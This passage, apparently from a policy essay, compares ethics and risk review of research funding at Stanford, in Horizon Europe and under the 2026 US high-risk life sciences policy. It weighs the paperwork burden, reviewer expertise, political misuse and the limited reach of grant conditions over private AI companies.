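- **Universities and other institutions** certify applications. They also set up a panel of at least five experts, which assesses the risks with the researchers and checks the safety plan every year.
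- **Funding agencies** look for dangerous projects that applicants have missed and send possible cases to the national body.
- **The national body** aims to make a recommendation within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe.

A researcher or institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false declaration. This gives a university a strong reason to check its own staff, which it lacks when the only requirement is a one-page statement to a friendly panel.

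The policy is much more lenient about AI. It allows purely computational research, even research that designs a new pathogen, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A proposal to make the pathogen would trigger review. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that OSTP will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Monitoring may come too late for this kind of work, since anyone can copy a published design.

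| | Stanford | Horizon Europe | US biology policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | All that HAI wants to fund | All that the Commission is about to fund | Those that might produce a dangerous result |
| Reviewers | Faculty panel | Commission and outside experts | Institution's panel, then national body |
| Strongest penalty | Advice not to fund | No grant | Up to five years without funding |
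| Later checks | Yearly update planned | Checks, reviews and audits | Yearly review of safety plans, plus audits |

### Paperwork

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complain in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. One Stanford engineer, after several exchanges with the panel, similarly said that its questions were never going to change the design.

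The burden of risk review depends heavily on whether it takes place before or after the winning proposals are chosen. NSF made roughly 5,700 research grants in FY 2025. If AI's share of them matched its 11% share of the planned budget, about 620 were for AI, and assigning two readers to each would require some 1,250 readings. At NSF's 18% success rate, reviewing every AI proposal instead of only the winners would require nearly 7,000. Either way, all 3,500 or so applicants would have to write a statement. At two hours each, that comes to about 7,000 hours across the country, or less than four years of one person's full-time work. That effort is worthwhile if it improves even a few projects. Longer forms and repeated revisions would take far more time, but Bernstein and colleagues expect that initial screening by staff could halve the number of proposals faculty have to review.

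Dawson and colleagues propose adding a review after the research is over. This would mean more paperwork, but the reviewers would know what had actually happened.

### Reviewers without the expertise

Reviewers tend to find the harms they already know about. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the first 35 small projects into 14 themes, and none of them was about people losing control of an AI system. The panel included computer scientists, but most of the departments represented on it were in the humanities and social sciences. A panel of machine learning researchers might have made the opposite mistake and missed the risk to students likely to drop out.

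Review panels with mixed expertise help, particularly if applicants can respond to their questions. Stanford's reviewers asked one team how it would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The researchers explained that sea level doesn't rise more near an ice sheet than elsewhere, and the panel dropped the point. For advanced AI, a funder could add a specialist from CAISI or a similar body to the panel for the few projects that need one.

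### Political use

A condition written to prevent harm also gives officials a way to block research they dislike. The White House has the final say on every agency's plan for carrying out the biology policy. Administrations also differ on what counts as harm. Bias was the most common risk in Stanford's projects, yet in 2025 NSF ended many grants on related subjects. Discussing bias in a risk statement could therefore have given officials a reason to cancel the applicant's grant.

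Even a condition with a widely shared aim can be too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the new limits could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

Bernstein and colleagues respond to the worry about academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is reasonable for one institute's grants, but much less so for a funder as large as NSF. A better safeguard is a short list of serious harms, fixed before anyone applies, with reviewers who have to publish their decisions. The biology policy goes part of the way, since the national body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would establish a review board in law, so a later president could not abolish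 it by executive order.

### Research without public money

The most serious objection is that grant conditions don't apply to the companies building the most advanced AI. Biology has a similar gap. Federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain dangerous agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The 2026 policy narrows the gap by requiring institutions that take federal life sciences money to report their other dangerous work, whoever pays for it. But stopping such research everywhere would take new laws, according to the policy itself.

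Making risk review a condition of federal grants works on universities because they depend on those grants. It would have much less effect on AI companies, since American firms invested about 37 times as much in AI in 2024 as federal agencies spent on AI research.

Conditions on university research would still do some good. Universities publish methods that anyone can use, including the companies, and train many of the people the companies hire. Stanford's organisers also reported that firms were interested in creating similar panels, though a company's own panel would have trouble stopping a profitable product.

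A government could go further and copy the reporting rule from biology, requiring a company that accepts public money for one AI project to disclose dangerous work in the rest of its research. A leading developer would probably turn down a $1.5 million award on those terms, so the government would have to attach the condition to something the company wanted much more, such as a large contract to supply AI to federal agencies.
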